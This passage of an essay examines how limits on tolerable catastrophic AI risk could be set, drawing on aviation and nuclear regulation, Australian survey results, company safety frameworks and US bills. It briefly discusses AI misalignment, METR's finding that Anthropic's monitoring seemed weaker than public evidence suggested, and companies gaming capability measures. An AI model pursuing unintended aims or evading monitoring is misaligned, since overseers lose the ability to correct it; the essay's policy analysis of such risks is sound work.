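| Choose a capability to stand in for the risk | Guiding a novice through growing a virus | Mostly empirical |
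| Decide the response | Add safeguards, notify a regulator, or stop | Mixed |

A limit on AI risk can leave out the harms people care about most. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a rule that counts only direct effects, which would cover deaths in an attack but not workers who lose their jobs to AI. Most Americans expect AI to eliminate jobs, so they could fairly object if nobody asked them about such a rule. Some regulators also give certain people extra protection. For example, US oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits for places such as schools, hospitals and prisons.

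How strict a limit should be also depends on how many dangers it covers. US regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million from each of three dangers of a rocket launch: flying debris, toxic gas and blast. They later switched to a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which is about as strict. If a launch company applied the new limit to each danger separately, it would triple the total risk allowed while appearing to follow the rule.

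Aviation measures risk per flight-hour, and the nuclear industry measures it per reactor per year. For AI, a 12-month period would fit the business calendar but could miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. US nuclear rules also limit the area they consider, to one mile from a plant for the risk to individuals and 50 miles for the risk to the population. But people use the same AI model all over the world, so its harms could occur anywhere.

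Someone also has to choose a baseline for measuring the risk a model adds. Cyberattacks would happen without AI, so it makes sense to limit how much a model adds to them. But a company could argue that its rivals will soon release an equally capable model, so its own adds almost nothing. If every company reasons this way, each can stay within its limit while the total danger grows. Whether to allow that excuse is partly a question about responsibility, on which machine learning researchers have no special competence.

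To get from a tolerable risk to a capability that a developer can test for, specialists need a risk model, which traces how a model's abilities could lead to harm. In a very simple one, *n* is the number of people who try each year to start an epidemic with the model's help, *s* is the share of them whom safeguards stop, and *g* is the extra chance of success that the model gives each of the others. The added risk per year is then roughly

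$$n(1-s)g$$

Suppose the public will tolerate a risk of 1 in 10,000 per year. If 20 people try and safeguards stop 95% of them, one gets through in an average year, so *g* can be at most 1 in 10,000. If intelligence agencies then discover that 200 people are trying, the limit on *g* falls to 1 in 100,000, although the model and the public's tolerance have not changed.

No single group of experts can supply all three numbers. Governments know most about would-be attackers, developers about their safeguards, and virologists about how much the model would help an attacker. A company will also be tempted to produce a low total. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about separate stages of an attack, such as acquiring a pathogen or releasing it.

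The last step is to decide what happens when a model exceeds the limit. Many industries use two limits. Above the upper one, the activity can't go ahead. Between the two it can, but the operator has to keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. Engineers can estimate those costs, but their training doesn't equip them to judge how much more counts as "grossly". Because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable, Koessler and colleagues don't want decisions to follow automatically from a limit for now. Exceeding it could instead lead to more tests or a regulator's review.

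### Where acceptable levels come from

Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries. Many limit an individual's risk of death to one in a million per year. They agree much less about accidents that kill many people at once. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable likelihood of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from one in a million per year, for transporting dangerous substances in the UK, to one in 100 billion per year, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. An AI regulator copying an existing limit would have to choose among limits that differ by a factor of up to 100,000.

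Shipping regulators tried to weigh harms against benefits. They used aviation, which has good statistics and an excellent safety record, to work out how much economic benefit should accompany each expected death, then applied the same ratio to ships, measuring benefit by company revenue. Revenue would be a poor measure of AI's benefits, because a scientific discovery can help millions of people who never pay the developer anything.

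In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer acceptable levels of risk from how people already live. He compared the deaths per hour of exposure from activities such as skiing, driving and using electric power with the benefits of each. People seemed to accept about 1,000 times as much risk from activities they had chosen as from ones imposed on them. The accepted risk also rose roughly with the cube of the benefit, so an activity with twice the benefit could be about eight times as dangerous and still be accepted.

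Starr's method assumes that people are content with the balance of risks and benefits society has already reached. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues (1978) tested this in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* by asking 76 people about 30 activities and technologies. The respondents thought many of them were too dangerous, so people don't necessarily accept the risks they live with. But, consistent with Starr's data, they thought that higher risks were acceptable for more beneficial activities and that involuntary risks should be smaller.

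People's behavior shows little about how much catastrophic risk from AI they accept. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, but one who stopped would be no safer from a virus engineered with AI. Someone who fears extinction from AI can therefore keep using chatbots without contradicting herself.

In a later book, *Acceptable Risk* (1981), Fischhoff and colleagues argued that people accept options that carry risks, rather than the risks themselves. A patient may accept a 1% chance of dying in an operation that will probably cure her cancer, but refuse the same chance in an operation to straighten her nose. So a survey about acceptable risk should tell people what they would get in return and what the alternatives are.

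### What Australians said they would accept

*Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports results from the Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence, which questioned 933 Australians in 2025. It found that 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Eighty percent would support a ten-year delay in developing advanced AI to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay. About half would reject a 1% risk of catastrophe even if accepting it meant solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

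The question about a ten-year delay meets Fischhoff's standard better than the one about aviation, because it includes an alternative and what people would have to give up for it. But whether the delay is worthwhile depends on what "catastrophe" means. If it means that everyone dies, then cutting the risk by 4.5 percentage points prevents 360 million expected deaths in a world of 8 billion people. About 60 million people die each year, or 600 million in ten years. Leaving future generations aside, the delay would lead to more deaths than it prevents only if AI would have prevented more than 60% of all deaths in that decade. If a catastrophe kills a tenth of humanity, the delay prevents only 36 million expected deaths, and the break-even point falls to 6%. Someone who is very optimistic about medical AI could reasonably support the delay in the first case and oppose it in the second.

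### Where "4,000 times" comes from

Noetel compares the aviation standard with forecasts of catastrophe and concludes that the risk from AI is at least 4,000 times too high, or 30,000 times if AI experts are right. The University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) repeats both figures without showing how he got them.

The unit seems to be expected deaths per year. Noetel counts about 150 deaths a year from commercial flights and cites forecasts of a 2% to 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. These resemble the forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which included the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3% for extinction from AI. Suppose extinction kills 8 billion people, and a lesser catastrophe kills 10% of them, the cutoff that the Forecasting Research Institute uses in its questions about major catastrophes. If the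 superforecasters' 2% includes the 0.38%, the expected number of deaths per year over 75 years is

$$\frac{0.0038 \times 8\ \text{billion} + 0.0162 \times 0.8\ \text{billion}}{75} \approx 578{,}000$$

or about 3,900 times aviation's 150. With the experts' 3% and 12%, the result is about 4.2 million deaths a year, or 28,000 times aviation's. Both results round to Noetel's figures.

The result is very different in other units. Aviation's design limit for a catastrophic failure is one in a billion per flight-hour. If AI had the same chance of causing extinction each hour for 75 years, the total risk would be about 0.07%. The superforecasters' 0.38% is only about six times as high. The multiple is so much smaller because a plane crash and the end of humanity each count as one failure in this unit.

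The UK's nuclear limit, 1 in 10,000 per year, applies to one person's risk of death. Spread over 75 years, a 0.38% chance of extinction gives each person a risk of about 1 in 20,000 per year, half that limit. So the same forecast can be thousands of times too high, six times too high, or low enough to tolerate if the operator keeps reducing it.

Expected deaths per year seems the most defensible unit for extinction risk, because the other two ignore how many people would die together. Nuclear regulators set separate limits for accidents that kill many people, in addition to considering individual risk, for the same reason. But the 94% didn't choose expected deaths per year, and many of them may have meant only that they want to feel as safe with AI as they do on a plane.

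### How far to trust the answers

People's answers to surveys about risk often depend little on the size of the risk. In a well-known 1993 study, *Measuring Natural Resource Damages with Contingent Valuation*, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to stop birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. The people who would pay nearly as much to avoid a 1% chance of an electric shock as a 99% chance made a similar mistake.

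The 80% who supported a ten-year delay might therefore have been reacting to the words "catastrophe" and "delay" more than to the figures 5% and 0.5%. Researchers could test this by giving half of the respondents the original question and telling the rest that the delay would cut the risk from 0.5% to 0.05%. The second delay would prevent a tenth as many expected deaths. If 80% still supported it, a regulator shouldn't infer any particular number from their answers.

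The answers to SARA also look inconsistent. If everyone answered both questions, at least 44% of respondents must have wanted aviation-level safety without ruling out a 1% risk of catastrophe. Even if the catastrophe killed only a tenth of humanity, a 1% risk over 75 years would mean about 107,000 expected deaths a year, or 700 times as many as from aviation. These people may think solving climate change is worth an exception. In that case they don't have a single limit, and a regulator would need to know which benefits justify exceptions for them.

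Survey results also depend on which answers are available. Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) describes a survey of 2,010 people in which "balanced" rules were the most popular choice, but 69% chose strict rules when "balanced" was not an option. Respondents to SARA likewise had to choose between worrying that the government would regulate too little and worrying that it would regulate too much, and 74% chose too little. Some of them might have preferred to say that the government would get it about right.

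These problems make it hard to derive an exact limit from SARA, but its results still have some use. People who accept a delay of 10 or even 50 years clearly put a lot of weight on avoiding a catastrophe. A mini-public could turn that preference into a number by working through several levels of risk, with the expected deaths and lost benefits written out for each.

### When the experts' dispute decides

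Suppose the public has settled on a limit and a regulator compares it with the tournament's two estimates of extinction from AI by 2100:

| Limit | As a chance of extinction by 2100 | If the risk is 0.38% | If the risk is 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 expected deaths per year | 0.00014% | Too high | Too high |
| One in a billion per hour | 0.07% | Too high | Too high |
| 1 in 10,000 per person per year | 0.75% | Within the limit | Too high |
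| 1% in total | 1% | Within the limit | Too high |
| 5% in total | 5% | Within the limit | Within the limit |

If the public sets the limit at 1%, the superforecasters' estimate is below it and the experts' is above it. Whether the risk is acceptable then depends on which estimate is right. Specialists haven't settled this question, and the public isn't able to. Both estimates are above either of the aviation limits, so if the public chooses one of those, its choice decides the matter and the regulator can act without knowing which forecasters are right.

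The estimates still affect how much developers would have to reduce the risk. To get down to 0.07%, they would have to remove about 83% of it if the superforecasters are right and about 98% if the experts are. Those reductions might call for quite different measures.

A regulator with a 1% limit doesn't have to pick a side. It can average the two estimates, giving the experts' estimate a weight of *w*:

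$$3w + 0.38(1-w) > 1 \quad\text{when}\quad w > 0.24$$

So the average exceeds the limit for anyone who gives the experts more than about a quarter of the weight. A safety margin can also make the risk unacceptable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends margins that allow for errors in the estimates. If the regulator wanted the estimate to be at most a third of the limit, even 0.38% would be too high. The size of the margin depends on how much worse a missed danger is than a false alarm, so specialists shouldn't choose it alone.

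Any of these limits would also be hard to apply to a single model. The tournament's estimates cover everything AI might do until 2100, while a company must decide whether to release one model next month. If 100 major releases split a 1% risk limit equally, each could add 0.01%. But an equal split might be unfair to a developer whose model could cure a disease, and giving larger shares to whoever applies first would reward haste. The public might have strong views on how to divide the limit, and it is hard to see what a forecaster could add.

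### Who sets the limit now

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define the point at which severe risks would become intolerable. Raman and colleagues note that the companies' commitments and a parallel statement by 27 countries and the EU both call for input from a range of trusted actors.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the 12 company safety frameworks that followed on 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. They often set limits using words like "severe" or "acceptable" without explaining how anyone could tell whether a model had exceeded them. No company published the probability or severity of the dangers it had identified.

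Stelling and colleagues scored what the companies promised in these documents, so a company with careful private practices could still score badly. They assessed Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

A company can't have asked the public to approve a level of risk it hasn't stated. The public consultations that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have run on their models were mostly about how a chatbot or agent should behave, and didn't set a limit on catastrophic risk. Stelling and colleagues also found that it was often unclear who in a company had the final say or could veto a release. Several companies measured risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry.

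Raman and colleagues recommend setting thresholds through discussion among many stakeholders. They consulted people from universities, industry, government and civil society for their own recommendations. Such a group can notice a harm that a company overlooked, but it can't represent the patients and bus drivers who would bear the risk, because most of its members work on AI policy for a living.

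The law has so far mostly let companies decide how much AI risk is acceptable. Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets certain criteria. Under a draft that Raman and colleagues quote, developers had to state when they would stop because they couldn't keep a risk below an unacceptable level. Under the final code, each developer still specifies and justifies its own criteria for accepting a risk, though the AI Office can challenge them. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, so a company can reduce its risk of a fine by promising less.

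Three proposals in the US Congress would move some of the power to the government. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026), each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

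Officials with the power to block "dangerous" models would have to decide how dangerous is too dangerous. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate actors to set that limit, and an agency that answers to elected politicians does have a better claim than a company's board. But its staff could make the choice without announcing it, by approving some models and rejecting others. Congress could prevent this by setting the limit itself, or by requiring the agency to propose one and take public comments.

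The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that harm other people. For modest harms, this would give companies a reason to weigh the damage themselves, and courts would settle disputes afterwards. Liability would do much less about the largest risks, because a company can't pay more in damages than it can afford, and no one could sue after human extinction.

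### Checking a claim that the risk is low

Anthropic has claimed that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developer didn't intend. METR examined the claim in October in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or the way it had trained the models.

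METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A layperson could not have found any of this by reading the published report. METR had the technical skill and access to find it. Its reason for agreeing matters as much as its verdict, since a risk that is low because the models are limited could rise with the next model even if Anthropic's safeguards stay the same.

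But METR's review can't show whether the risk is acceptable, because "low" doesn't specify a limit. One reader might take it to mean a one-in-a-thousand chance, and another a one-in-a-million chance. Even with an agreed limit, someone would have to decide whether METR's best guess is strong enough evidence that the risk is below it. That decision depends on how much worse it is to miss a danger than to cause a needless delay.

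### Choosing a measure and choosing a limit

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The companies would need a way to measure capability, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

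A language model reads a text piece by piece and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. If *p*<sub>i</sub> is the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next, its perplexity over *N* pieces is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

A model that gives every correct piece a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing at random among ten equally likely options. A better predictor has a lower perplexity.

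Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought a perplexity limit would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. This can make a model better at breaking into networks, for example, without making it better at predicting text, so a company could stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous.

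Kaplan's objections are about facts, and machine learning researchers can test them. They could train several models to the same perplexity, give some of them extra reinforcement learning, and compare how well the models do at hacking or virology. If the results differed a lot, perplexity would be a poor measure, even if the public had voted for a very strict limit on it.

However, the choice of measure is only partly technical. Raman and colleagues point out that capability tests can imply a judgment about how much risk to tolerate. For example, a measure that ignores how well a model persuades people sets no limit on persuasion, which amounts to deciding that the harm persuasion can do matters less. Both companies also have a stake in the choice, since a measure might slow one of them down more than the other. Outside researchers should therefore help choose the measure, after the public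 has had a say in which harms it must cover.

Even if OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on a perfect measure, they would still have to decide how far beyond human ability a model may go and how strong the evidence for its safeguards must be. The answers depend on how much people want the benefits of more capable models and how much danger they would accept to get them. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Many people would agree, but they might disagree with each other about how large a chance of losing control is too large, and measuring perplexity can't settle that disagreement.
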